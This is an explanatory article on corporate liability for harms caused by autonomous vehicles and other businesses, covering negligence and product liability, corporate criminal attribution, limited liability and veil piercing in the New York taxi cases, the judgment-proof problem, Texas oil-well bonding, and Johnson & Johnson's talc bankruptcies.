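# Corporate liability for harms caused by autonomous systems: limited liability, criminal prosecution and insurance

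## How the law holds a company responsible for a death

Corporate liability is a company's own legal responsibility for harm that its business causes, separate from that of the people who own it, run it or work for it. A court can order a company to compensate the people it injures, and can also convict it of a crime. Judges and legislatures developed most of the rules for railways, factories and ships, where a person was nearly always at the controls. Lawyers now have to apply those rules to the self-steering machines that companies put on the street. The rules also matter before an accident, because a company that expects to pay for a death has a reason to spend money on preventing it.

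Suppose a company builds driverless delivery vans, writes their software and hires them out to supermarkets. A man crosses a side street carrying a large sheet of plywood. The software classifies the plywood as a road sign, so the van does not brake, and it hits and kills him. His family sues the company. A prosecutor decides whether to charge anyone with a crime. An insurer works out how much of the bill it has agreed to pay. These three processes are largely separate, follow different rules and can reach different results.

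### The family's claim

The family sues in tort, the branch of law that lets people claim money for a civil wrong without waiting for a prosecutor. They usually claim negligence, meaning that the company had a duty to take reasonable care and caused the death by failing to do so. The duty does not depend on a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including passers-by. Courts measure care partly by what the rest of the industry does, so a company that skipped a standard test is more likely to be found negligent. Complying with regulations usually does not protect it from liability. In this case, the family's lawyers would want to know whether the company ever tested the van on people carrying large objects, and what it did about earlier near misses.

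The family can also bring a claim over a defect in the van. Under product liability law, a company that supplies a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, such as a camera fitted crooked, and the company is liable for it no matter how careful the factory was. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, which every van shares. A software error will usually be a design defect, since every copy of the program is the same, and for design defects American law is less favorable to victims than its reputation suggests. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US judges follow, moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test that resembles negligence, according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Roughly, the family has to show that a better design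 was available at a reasonable cost. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product except where it forms part of a physical thing, so this obstacle might stop a claim over a chatbot but would not stop the family's claim over the van.

Strict liability holds a defendant responsible without proof of carelessness. American judges apply it to manufacturing defects and to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. They are slow to add to the list, and a delivery van on an ordinary street is not an obvious candidate. A company that takes reasonable care pays nothing under negligence for the deaths that still occur. Strict liability would make it pay for those deaths too,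 which gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court would have demanded, or to run fewer vans.

If the family wins, the court awards compensatory damages, which make up for the loss as far as money can. An American jury may add punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, if the company behaved badly enough. But most viable claims settle before a court awards anything. Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, reported one such settlement in June 2026, about three years after the death in Arizona that led to the suit. A settlement spares the family a trial, but it produces no ruling, so the next family faces the same legal doubts.

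### The prosecutor's decision

To secure a conviction, a prosecutor has to prove worse conduct than the family must prove to win damages. Phillip Morgan, the lawyer who contributed the legal half of McDermid and Porter's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, points out that a person can carelessly cause a death and owe damages for it without committing a crime. The van itself cannot be prosecuted because it is not a legal person.

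A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and stand trial. That is enough to convict it of many minor offences, which require no particular state of mind. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, which summarises a review by the official law reform body for England and Wales, reports over 5,000 convictions of companies and other organisations in the year to September 2020, many of them for breaking environmental or trading rules. Serious crimes are harder to attribute to a company because they usually require intent, knowledge, recklessness or dishonesty, and a company has no mind. Courts therefore need an attribution rule, which settles whose acts and state of mind count as the company's.

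American federal courts use the widest rule, under which a company is guilty of a crime committed by any employee who was doing the company's work and meant to benefit it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit, then quietly paid back five cents to keep the sugar from being shipped by water. Federal law banned such rebates. The trial court fined an assistant traffic manager $1,000 on each of six counts and the railroad $18,000 on each, or $108,000 in all. The railroad objected that its directors and stockholders had never authorised a crime, and that the fine punished innocent stockholders. The Supreme Court rejected these arguments. Employers already paid damages for wrongs their employees did on the job,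 and the justices saw themselves as going "only a step farther". They also reasoned that rebates had continued while only individuals faced punishment because the company kept the profit.

English judges took a much narrower view. Under the older English rule, a company was guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will", normally a board member, was guilty. The Law Commission describes a case against Barclays in which the courts held that even two top directors acting together might not qualify if they lacked authority for the deal in question. Small firms were easier to convict under this rule than large ones. According to a British government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), one or two directors run everything in a small firm, while prosecutors struggled to find any single person in a large company who met the test.

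Parliament has since widened corporate criminal liability. Under a provision of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, whatever their job title. Good compliance procedures are no defence. The change may still produce few trials. An earlier version, limited to economic crimes, took effect in December 2023. Prosecutors had brought no cases under it by May 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

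A third approach locates fault in the organisation's own procedures, management or culture. Australia's federal code lets a court find intent in a corporate culture that encouraged or permitted the offence, and Britain's 2007 homicide statute centres on how a company organised its activities. *The Road to Realising Modern Vehicular Responsibility* (Oh, 2020) recommends that New Zealand adopt the Australian model for makers of driverless vehicles. The Law Commission found the culture approach promising but declined to recommend it as a general replacement for the English rule. It also rejected the American rule, citing criticism of it in the United States and a lack of safeguards against overuse.

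A conviction normally leads to a fine, since a company cannot go to prison. For most serious crimes in Britain the fine has no upper limit, and the sentencing guidelines allow fines that may put a company out of business in some cases. British prosecutors also have few ways to settle a case over a death. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges and later drop them if the company pays and meets conditions, but these agreements are largely limited to crimes such as fraud and bribery. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this restriction to make some prosecutors more hesitant to act at all.

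### Who pays

Suppose the court awards the family $30 million, and the company has $5 million in assets and no insurance. The family can take the $5 million, unless other creditors collect it first. The remaining $25 million goes unpaid. Limited liability prevents the family from collecting it from the shareholders, who can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts, including damages it owes to people it has injured. The rule protects shareholders only as investors, so one who personally rewired the brakes would still be liable for doing so.

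The usual justification for limited liability is that large businesses need money from people who will never help to run them. A van company might raise $200 million from thousands of investors. Without limited liability, each of them could lose their home and savings because of mistakes by engineers they cannot supervise, and many would not invest. Shareholders would also have to monitor each other's wealth, since a creditor would pursue the richest first. A share would then be riskier for a rich buyer than for a poor one, and strangers could hardly trade it at one price on an exchange. With limited liability, every buyer knows in advance that they can lose no more than they paid for the share.

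Some of the cost of accidents then falls on the victims. A bank that lends to the company can charge more interest or ask the owners for a guarantee, but the man with the plywood had no chance to bargain. Damages beyond what the company owns also give it no further reason to be careful. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too little to pay the damages it owes. Van der Merwe and colleagues count this among the main reasons tort law alone cannot make companies careful about very large harms.

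Liability insurance covers part of the shortfall. In return for a premium, an insurer pays damages that the policyholder owes to others, up to a limit. If the van company has a policy with a $10 million limit, the family can hope for $15 million instead of $5 million. The insurer usually pays for the defence lawyers too, which gives it a large say in whether to settle. It ordinarily owes the family money only if the company is liable or the insurer agrees to settle, so any doubt about the family's claim also makes the insurance payment less certain.

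Policies also exclude some kinds of loss, and harm that the policyholder intended is a standard exclusion. General business policies commonly exclude road accidents, which companies insure separately, and a company can rarely pass a criminal fine on to an insurer. Insurance may weaken a company's reasons for taking care, because someone else bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance may also strengthen those reasons if the insurer can tell safe vans from dangerous ones and charges less for the safe ones.

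### When nobody is driving

If a human employee had been driving, the family would only need to show that the driver was not looking, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work. Without a driver, they have to prove that something was wrong with the design or the testing, which requires expert witnesses and the company's internal records. Prosecutors also lack their usual defendant, the driver. Oh shows that New Zealand's traffic offences assume a human driver, and that some are so loosely worded that they might apply to a passenger who controlled nothing.

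Putting a person back in the van to watch the software is of limited help, because people do this job badly. McDermid and Porter describe an experiment in which Volvo told drivers that their automated car would not react to emergencies and that they must brake themselves. A third braked promptly, a third braked late after waiting to see what the car would do, and a third never braked. A monitor gives the family an employee to blame, but it is fair to ask how much blame that employee deserves.

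Responsibility is also hard to assign because companies divide software work among many people. In the plywood case, one engineer may have known that the system confused flat panels with signs, another set the threshold for braking, and a manager approved the street. Each decision might look sensible on its own. Even the American rule, the widest of the three, works poorly here, because it attributes an employee's guilt to the company and there may be no guilty employee. Britain's new senior manager rule has the same problem. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with lies, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. In its example, a company's AI system sends false statements to investors, and since nobody checked them, no employee knew they were false. Rules about faulty organisation work better in such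 cases. In its earlier review, the Law Commission concluded that, for crimes of negligence, a court should be able to convict a company that was collectively negligent, even if no individual was.

The last difficulty is that nobody may have expected the machine to do what it did. Courts usually refuse damages for unforeseeable injuries, and a company might argue that the software's surprising behaviour, rather than its own conduct, caused the death. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot run by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light. A bus driver braked hard, the bus hit the robot, and up to nine passengers were injured. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the company blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Probably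 nobody foresaw that combination, but anybody could have foreseen that a robot would sometimes misread a traffic light. Whether an accident was foreseeable therefore depends largely on how broadly the judge describes it. The broad description seems fairer when the company chose to put the robot on the street.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel, concluded that English common law can handle most civil claims over AI, the Law Gazette reports, but warned that victims may go uncompensated where they cannot prove causation. Insurers have trouble pricing the risk because they set premiums from past claims, and a new kind of van has none. They also count on accidents being mostly independent, so that few policyholders have a bad month at the same time. But every van in the fleet runs the same software, so a program that mistakes a man for a road sign on one street will make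 the same mistake on others.

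## Limited liability at work: the New York taxi case of 1966

The family in the van example was left $25 million short because the company had few assets. Owners can also arrange in advance for a company to have few assets. New York taxi owners were doing this by the 1950s, and in 1966 a man hit by one of their cabs asked the state's highest court to make an owner pay.

### Ten companies, twenty cabs

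A taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City in about 1962 and severely injured him. *Walkovsky v Carlton* (Fuld, 1966) sets out the facts as Walkovszky's lawyers alleged them. Seon Cab Corporation owned the cab, one other cab and apparently nothing else that a victim could seize. William Carlton held shares in Seon and in nine more companies, each with two cabs. The ten companies shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. Each cab carried $10,000 of liability insurance, the legal minimum. Walkovszky sued the driver, all ten companies and their shareholders, including Carlton.

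Fleets commonly worked this way. *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (Street, 1958), a New York trial court decision, describes a family that held 300 cabs through 150 companies. One of the cabs hit a 39-year-old woman on 42nd Street and fractured her pelvis. The family's claims adjusters offered her $3,500. They told the judge they could not go higher because the company had guaranteed only $5,000 for an injury to one person and owned nothing but two cabs worth $2,300 each. It did hold two city taxi licences, or medallions, with a market price of about $17,000 each, but no law let an injured person seize a medallion.

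In 1937, 380 companies owned the city's 8,424 fleet cabs. By 1958, 2,120 companies owned 6,816 fleet cabs, so the average company's fleet had fallen from 22 cabs to about three. Small companies paid a lower rate of income tax, which explained some of the change, but Street concluded that the main motive was to avoid paying damages. One large fleet's records showed about one injury claim per cab per year. An owner with twenty cabs could therefore expect about twenty claims a year and plan for them as a regular expense, like fuel or tyres.

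Carlton asked the courts to throw out the claim against him personally before any trial. At that stage, judges take the alleged facts as true and decide whether those facts would be enough for the plaintiff to win. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, ruled five to two that the facts alleged against Carlton would not be enough.

Judge Fuld, writing for the majority, began from the rule that people may form a company for the very purpose of escaping personal liability. If the ten companies were really a single business, Walkovszky could collect from all ten, which had twenty cabs between them, instead of from one company with two. He could collect from Carlton personally only if Carlton was running the taxis as his own business, with the companies as dummies. Walkovszky's lawyers had not alleged the facts to support that second claim. They said that the companies had too little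 capital and had mixed their assets together, but not that Carlton moved his personal funds in and out of the companies whenever it suited him.

Fuld also rejected the argument that splitting up the fleet was a fraud on the public. Thousands of New York drivers each owned a single cab through a company with the minimum insurance, and nobody thought that fraudulent. If $10,000 was too little for an injured pedestrian, he reasoned, the legislature should raise the minimum.

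A driver who owns one cab may have nothing more to offer a victim, which weakens the comparison with owner-drivers. Judge Keating made roughly this point in dissent. He thought the legislature had set the minimum cover for people who could not afford more, and had assumed that owners with real money would buy more to protect it. Carlton had instead deliberately given the companies too little capital and drained their income as it came in. Keating would have held personally liable any shareholder who took part in running a company that served the public and never had enough capital for the injuries it was certain to cause. He would have spared owners whose companies earned too little to pay for more insurance, or began with enough capital and later ran into financial trouble.

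Walkovszky's lawyers rewrote the complaint to allege that Carlton and the other owners were running the fleet in their individual capacities. In the New York Appellate Division's *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), four of the five judges on the intermediate court accepted the new version, while the fifth thought the additions were vague conclusions with no facts behind them. In November 1968, in the New York Court of Appeals' *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968), all seven judges of the state's highest court let the claim go ahead but stressed that Walkovszky would still have to prove it at trial. So Carlton could still be held liable after the 1966 decision, which had set out what victims needed to show. Most of the evidence for it would be in the owner's own account books.

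### When courts pierce the veil

A court "pierces the corporate veil" when it makes shareholders pay a company's debts. New York's judges say they will do this whenever necessary "to prevent fraud or to achieve equity", but that standard is vague. In practice they ask whether the owner used control of the company for personal rather than company business. An owner who pays household bills from the company account, or moves money around without keeping records, is at much greater risk than one who owns ten companies with almost no assets but keeps proper books for each.

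California's judges were more willing to treat a lack of capital as a reason in itself to hold owners personally liable. Keating relied on a California case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool had never had substantial assets, and it lost its lease on the pool because it did not pay the rent. Justice Traynor wrote that owners are personally liable if they provide inadequate capital and actively take part in running the company. Carlton would have had difficulty avoiding liability under that test if the allegations were true.

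In the best-known count of these cases, published in 1991, the American law professor Robert Thompson examined about 1,600 reported decisions. Judges pierced the veil in about 40% of them. That is higher than the word "exceptional" suggests, but the sample contains only disputes that somebody thought worth fighting to a written decision, and most people with a claim against a company with few or no assets never get that far. The rate was lower in tort cases, at about 31%, than in contract cases, at about 42%. This seems the wrong way round, because a supplier, unlike a pedestrian, can check a company's finances before extending credit. In every successful case the company had only a few shareholders or belonged to another company. Thompson found no case in which the shareholders of a publicly traded company had to pay.

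### What a company with little to lose will spend on safety

Carlton's companies were deliberately set up to be judgment-proof, meaning they had too few assets to pay the damages a court might award against them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how much this weakens a company's incentive to take care.

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm and has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Precautions costing $300,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. On average they would prevent $500,000 of harm a year (0.5% of $100 million), so they are worth buying. But a company with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million. Under strict liability, the precautions would save it an average of only $100,000 a year (0.5% of $20 million), so it does not buy them.

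In symbols, let L be the harm, y the company's assets, c the cost of the precautions and d the amount by which they reduce the probability of an accident. Society is better off with the precautions if d × L is greater than c. For a company with less than L in assets, they pay only if d × y is greater than c. With the numbers above, y has to be more than $300,000 divided by 0.005, which is $60 million. (This assumes that the company cares only about average costs, and it ignores the small effect of the spending on the company's own assets.)

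Negligence gives companies a somewhat stronger incentive to take precautions here than strict liability does. A company that takes the required care owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the precautions remove the entire 1% chance of losing its assets. It will therefore buy them if it has more than $30 million, but the company with $20 million still will not.

A company with few assets is also too willing to enter a dangerous business. Without precautions, accidents do an average of $1 million of harm a year, but the company with $20 million expects to lose only $200,000 a year to them. It will go ahead if the business earns more than $200,000 a year before those losses. Even with precautions, harm and care together cost $800,000 a year, so a business that earns $300,000 before these costs should not exist, yet this company would run it.

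The company also has little reason to insure voluntarily. At a fair price, full cover would cost a careful company $500,000 a year, and four-fifths of that would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can see whether the company takes the precautions, the insurer charges $1 million without them and $500,000 with them. Spending $300,000 on precautions then saves the company $500,000 in premiums, so it takes care, as a rich company would.

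If the insurer cannot see whether a company takes the precautions, it has to charge the same premium either way, so the company saves nothing by spending $300,000 on them. The insurer expects the company to skip them and charges $1 million. Compulsory insurance can also make some companies less careful. A company with $70 million and no insurance would take the precautions, because they save it $350,000, but it stops taking them once it has full cover at a fixed price. The $1 million premium still keeps out businesses that cannot cover the harm they do, so compulsory insurance has some value even when it doesn't make companies more careful.

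Insurers can observe some kinds of care more easily than others. In Shavell's example, an insurer can check cheaply that a plant has a particular safety valve, but not how well it trains its operators. Insurers can also leave part of each loss with the policyholder so that it still has something to lose. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, lists this along with inspections, individually priced premiums and refusing to cover careless firms, and argues that insurance reduces harm only where such efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates.

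The law could instead require companies to have a minimum amount of capital. That guarantees they have something to lose, but it shuts out a careful small company that could easily pay for the harm it causes on average, though not for a full disaster. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected damage of only about $100,000. He notes that compulsory insurance can also wrongly exclude companies with few assets.

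New York's $10,000 insurance minimum was far from full cover. The premium reflected only the first $10,000 of harm from each injury, however badly the cabs might hurt people. Beyond the insurance, Seon could lose only its two mortgaged cabs.

### A test in the Texas oilfields

Shavell's argument is theoretical, and real managers might take care for reasons the model leaves out, such as reputation or conscience. Texas made it possible to test the argument in 2001, when it passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to back their environmental obligations with a bond, a guarantee that someone else will pay if the producer does not. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to study what happened when producers could less easily use bankruptcy to avoid environmental costs.

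Producers came under the rule when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies that had to comply in March were much like those that had until September. Boomhower could compare the two groups under the same oil prices and other conditions.

Many small producers left the industry. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, about 16% of companies left at renewal when the rule first applied to them, compared with about 10% that would ordinarily have left. The exit rate among the smallest fifth of established producers rose to 28% that year from about 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Output from all but the largest fifth fell by about 5%, with no comparable fall at renewal in the surrounding years.

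After the rule took effect, companies leaving the industry also left fewer orphan wells, which are wells abandoned without being plugged that the state then has to deal with. The number fell from about 0.08 for each lease they operated to about 0.025, and the total fell from about 16 a month to three. Violations of state rules fell by about 23%. These environmental results come from comparing the periods before and after the change, which is weaker evidence than the staggered renewal dates because something else might have changed at the same time. But anything else would have had to affect mainly small companies, because large drillers' violations of water protection rules did not shift noticeably, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

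Only part of the improvement came from drillers taking more care. The small drillers with the worst records left, and larger companies with better records took over most of the production. Shavell's model predicts both the extra care and the departures. The Texas rule also at least partly met the condition for compulsory insurance to work, because insurers based premiums on each driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

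The rule did not solve the problem permanently. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studies transfers of American wells between companies. The Ford School of Public Policy says the data cover hundreds of thousands of transfers in four states, including Texas, from 1992 to 2023. Wells that earn little tend to pass to companies that earn little, and after a transfer they produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. As with the taxi fleets, the liability ends up with a company that cannot pay it. In May 2026 the bill for plugging and cleaning up orphan wells in Texas was a record $202 million, as Cowan (2026) reported in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*.

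### Should shareholders pay the rest?

Compulsory insurance keeps limited liability in place and tries to cover the damages that it leaves unpaid. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) proposed making shareholders pay instead. If a company could not pay all the damages it owed, its shareholders would owe the shortfall in proportion to their holdings. Suppose victims win $100 million from a company worth $20 million. A shareholder with 1% of the company would owe $800,000, and one with a thousandth of 1% would owe $800. Banks and suppliers could not claim from shareholders in this way, because they can protect themselves by contract.

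Hansmann and Kraakman extend Shavell's argument by adding that debt makes the problem worse. A lender with security over the company's property is paid before the victims, so an owner who finances the company mostly with such loans leaves victims even less. Owners can also close a company and take out the money before anyone knows that its products cause disease. State laws commonly let victims pursue former shareholders for only three to five years after a company dissolves, but some injuries take decades to appear.

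Limited liability also gives a taxi owner a reason to put a new cab in a separate company. If the owner adds a third cab to a company that has two, anyone injured by the first two can claim against the value of the third. Forming a new company for the third cab avoids this and costs less than most precautions. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a study of hazardous industries which found that an unusually large number of small companies formed in them between 1967 and 1980. The study did not record how many were subsidiaries of larger companies, so some may not have been independent small businesses.

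Under the proposed rule of proportional liability, what a shareholder owes does not depend on what anyone else can pay, so strangers can still trade the shares at one price. This addresses one of the standard defences of limited liability, that shareholders would otherwise have to monitor each other's wealth.

Collecting the money is harder, because a large company may have hundreds of thousands of shareholders, many of them owing less than it would cost to sue them. The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander pointed out that a state court might also lack power over shareholders who live elsewhere. Hansmann and Kraakman's reply, *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, treats this as a question of procedure, and Alexander had shown how a federal law could get around it. Shareholders would also have to cover only the damages that the company and its insurers could not pay. Even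 so, a victim who has already waited years for a judgment might wait many more years to be paid.

Shareholders could also try to escape liability by selling their shares. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims, or at an earlier date if managers already knew then that claims were very likely. This rule would stop investors from escaping through a last-minute sale, but shares in dangerous companies could still end up with people whom American courts cannot reach. Joseph Grundfest, another law professor, argued that financial markets would move the shares to such people quickly and cheaply. Hansmann and Kraakman answered that these arrangements would cost money, that lawmakers could block many of them, and that even if evasion succeeded completely, victims would be roughly where they are now. The point about victims is fair, but it leaves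 out the expense of setting up a system that everyone then evades.

The effect on investment is the hardest objection to settle. Savers who own a little of every company might dislike even a small chance of having to pay damages, and companies might borrow more and issue fewer shares. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that damages rarely exceed a big company's entire value, so the price of most shares should hardly move. They can also point to California, which held shareholders liable for their proportion of company debts until 1931 without driving business away. But that was before thousands of victims sued at once, and before ordinary savers held shares in hundreds of companies through funds. Hansmann and Kraakman say the choice is an empirical question that cannot yet be settled on the evidence.

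New York's courts saw many unpaid victims in the 1950s, and Texas taxpayers are paying for another kind of uncompensated harm, though some defenders of limited liability doubt that there is much to fix. The case for change seems strongest for owners like Carlton, who are few, easy to find and able to decide how the business runs. Shavell similarly argues that extending liability to others reduces risk only to the extent that they have assets of their own and can control what the company does. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes a federal law that would make the people who actually controlled a company at the time of the wrongful act liable for its torts, whether or not they held shares. Victims could usually enforce it in one lawsuit, while the proportional rule might need thousands. Passive investors in public companies would keep their protection, so share prices would put less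 pressure on managers to be careful.

### Splitting up a robotaxi fleet

An owner could copy Carlton's arrangement with driverless taxis. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars worth $100,000 each, and a 10% chance each year of a crash that does $10 million of harm. A maintenance programme costing $300,000 a year would cut that chance to 5%. If one company owns the whole fleet, it has $100 million in assets and would have to pay for the crash in full. The programme saves it $500,000 a year, so it buys it. Now suppose the owner moves the cars into 500 companies with two cars each. A crash can then cost the owner only the two cars of one company, worth $200,000, and the programme saves just $10,000 a year. The streets are as dangerous as before, and the owner no longer has a financial reason to pay for the programme. (The example leaves out insurance, so the real effect would depend on how much cover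 the state requires for driverless cars and whether premiums follow maintenance.)

The arrangement would probably protect a robotaxi owner less well than it protected Carlton. Fuld described an earlier New York case in which a taxi company called Terminal did not own the cabs or hold shares in the companies that did. But its name was on their doors, and it serviced, inspected, repaired and dispatched them, and the court made it pay for a crash. A robotaxi fleet is even more centralised, since the same software drives every car and the same staff monitor them. Lawyers for an injured pedestrian could plausibly argue that the 500 companies and the central operator are one business. If a court agreed, the pedestrian could collect from the fleet's assets, but not from the personal wealth of the people behind it. Limited liability would also protect a parent company, which would often be the shareholder.

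A pedestrian who can show that the driving system was defective, or that the software developer was careless in testing it, can also sue the developer for its own wrong without piercing the corporate veil. Walkovszky had no such defendant, because the negligence he alleged was the driver's. Dividing the cars among separate companies therefore does little to protect a developer that sells the system under its own name and has money to pay damages. To get the same protection, the developer would have to put the software into a company with few assets, which would license it to the companies that own the cars.

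This division also affects who can take precautions. The owners of two-car companies can keep the sensors clean and replace worn brakes, but they cannot retrain the driving software. If only they are realistically likely to pay for a crash, the threat of damages falls on people who cannot fix its most likely cause. If a software update stops the cars from detecting pedestrians carrying plywood, cars from many of the 500 companies may crash in the same week, and each victim would have a claim against a different company that owns only two cars.

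## Parent companies and subsidiaries: Johnson &amp; Johnson's talc bankruptcies

Limited liability also protects a shareholder that is itself a company. Lawyers call the owner the parent and the company it owns the subsidiary. The parent can lose the subsidiary but keeps everything else it owns.

Limited liability protects a parent company well when its subsidiary has few assets. But the subsidiary that sold baby powder for Johnson & Johnson, the American healthcare company, also sold many other well-known products and was worth tens of billions of dollars. People suing over the powder could try to collect all of it. Tens of thousands of women sued, alleging that asbestos in the talc had given them ovarian cancer. According to Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026), the company denies that the powder contained asbestos or causes cancer. It stopped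 selling the talc version in the United States in 2020 and worldwide in 2023. Between 2021 and 2025, it tried three times to settle the claims through the bankruptcy of a subsidiary created for the purpose.

### The Texas two-step

A company's bankruptcy normally covers its whole business. A judge supervises the company's major decisions, and its shareholders get nothing until it has paid its creditors, unless the creditors agree otherwise. Companies with many injury claims have used a manoeuvre called the Texas two-step to avoid this.

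The first step uses a Texas law that lets a company split into two or more new ones and choose which of them gets each asset and debt. One new company takes the business and the other takes the injury claims. In the second step, the company with the claims files under Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a company rearrange its debts instead of closing down.

Johnson & Johnson did this in October 2021. Its old consumer company went out of business and two others replaced it, according to the law firm Tucker Arensberg's *LTL's Bankruptcy Case Was Dismissed*. One, a new consumer company, took the products. The other, LTL Management, took the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy two days later.

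A Chapter 11 filing immediately halts lawsuits against the company that files. The judge in LTL's bankruptcy extended this protection to Johnson & Johnson itself, which had never filed. The company can then propose a plan that pays every claimant from one fund, and if enough claimants vote for it, the plan binds the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *Third Circuit Dismisses Johnson & Johnson Bankruptcy and Novel Mass-Tort Approach* reports that supporters consider this more orderly and efficient than thousands of lawsuits, while critics call it a loophole for large companies. The supporters have a point. Juries have awarded some talc users enormous sums and others nothing, while a fund can treat similar cases alike and reserve money for people who fall ill later. But claimants lose the chance of a jury trial, which gives them much of their bargaining power.

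If LTL had received the claims and no money, it would have resembled one of Carlton's taxi companies. Claimants could then have asked a court to undo the division, because the law forbids debtors from moving assets out of their creditors' reach. Companies therefore often add a funding agreement, in which richer members of the group promise to pay the claims. The law firm Baker Botts says this is meant to weaken the argument that the division cheated creditors. LTL's agreement entitled it to as much as $61.5 billion from Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company, so it was far from judgment-proof. Johnson & Johnson mainly gained a different way of settling the claims, through a single negotiation without juries.

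### Three filings and three dismissals

The bankruptcy judge in New Jersey let the first case continue. He found that LTL was in financial distress because it had to defend thousands of separate lawsuits, and that the division had not harmed creditors, according to the law firm Cadwalader's *Third Circuit Dismisses J&J Affiliate LTL's Talc Liability Chapter 11 Filing*.

In January 2023 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, reversed this ruling. Judge Thomas Ambro wrote that Chapter 11 was appropriate "only for entities facing financial distress" (American Bankruptcy Institute, *Third Circuit Reverses and Dismisses J&J's 'Baby Powder' Chapter 11 Case*, 2023). LTL was not in distress because it could draw on the $61.5 billion. The court compared the funding agreement to "an ATM disguised as a contract" (Reorg, 2023). A company does not have to be insolvent to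 file (JD Supra, *3rd Circuit Court Dismisses Johnson & Johnson's Texas Two-Step*), and the judges accepted that LTL's position might worsen as the lawsuits continued. They did not decide whether the two-step was an improper litigation tactic.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *The Music Stops on the Texas Two Step* (2023) points out that the ruling left companies with a dilemma. If they fund the new company generously, it may be too rich to qualify for bankruptcy, but if they fund it too little, claimants can attack the division as a way of cheating them.

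Johnson & Johnson replaced the $61.5 billion agreement with a narrower one, and in April 2023 LTL filed again, about two hours after its first case had formally ended. Johnson & Johnson offered up to $8.9 billion, compared with $2 billion in 2021, and said that more than 60,000 claimants supported the deal. It would have paid the money over 25 years, and the $8.9 billion was the present value of those payments, meaning the sum that would cover them all if the company set it aside at the start and earned interest on it. In July 2023 the bankruptcy judge dismissed this case too, because LTL still had access to enough money that it was not in immediate financial distress.

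Johnson & Johnson gathered votes before filing its third bankruptcy attempt. In May 2024 it proposed a plan through LTL, by then renamed LLT Management, and said the plan would resolve 99.75% of the pending talc lawsuits. The company used another division under Texas law to create Red River Talc, which filed for bankruptcy in Houston that September with an offer of $9 billion. ABI notes that the plan would have ended claims against every Johnson & Johnson company and hundreds of others, including shops that had sold the powder. Claimants could not opt out, even if they had voted against the plan.

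The plan relied on a special provision for asbestos cases, which requires 75% of voting claimants to approve it. At first only 70% did. The figure rose to 83% after one law firm changed the votes of its 11,000 clients from no to yes. According to ABI, Judge Christopher Lopez found in March 2025 that claimants had cast more than 90,000 votes, but "at least half of them cannot count".

Lopez also objected to the protection for companies that were not bankrupt. In a 2024 case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot end victims' claims against other parties without the victims' consent. Red River argued that the ban did not apply to a plan that paid claimants in full. He rejected this argument and dismissed the case, according to Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release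 Issues* (2025).

None of these rulings made the two-step illegal. Another company could still try it with less funding or a better-run vote, and ABI comments that the Red River opinion did nothing to discourage companies from filing other mass injury cases in Houston if they avoid the mistakes made in Red River.

### The talc claims now

Johnson & Johnson did not appeal the Red River ruling and went back to fighting the lawsuits in court, according to Chapman's *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (2026). The verdicts varied widely. In October 2025 a California jury awarded $966 million to the family of one woman. In June 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that the company had not been negligent in a case about three women who died of ovarian cancer, according to The Straits Times' *Johnson & Johnson beats lawsuit alleging that talc caused 3 women's cancer* (2026).

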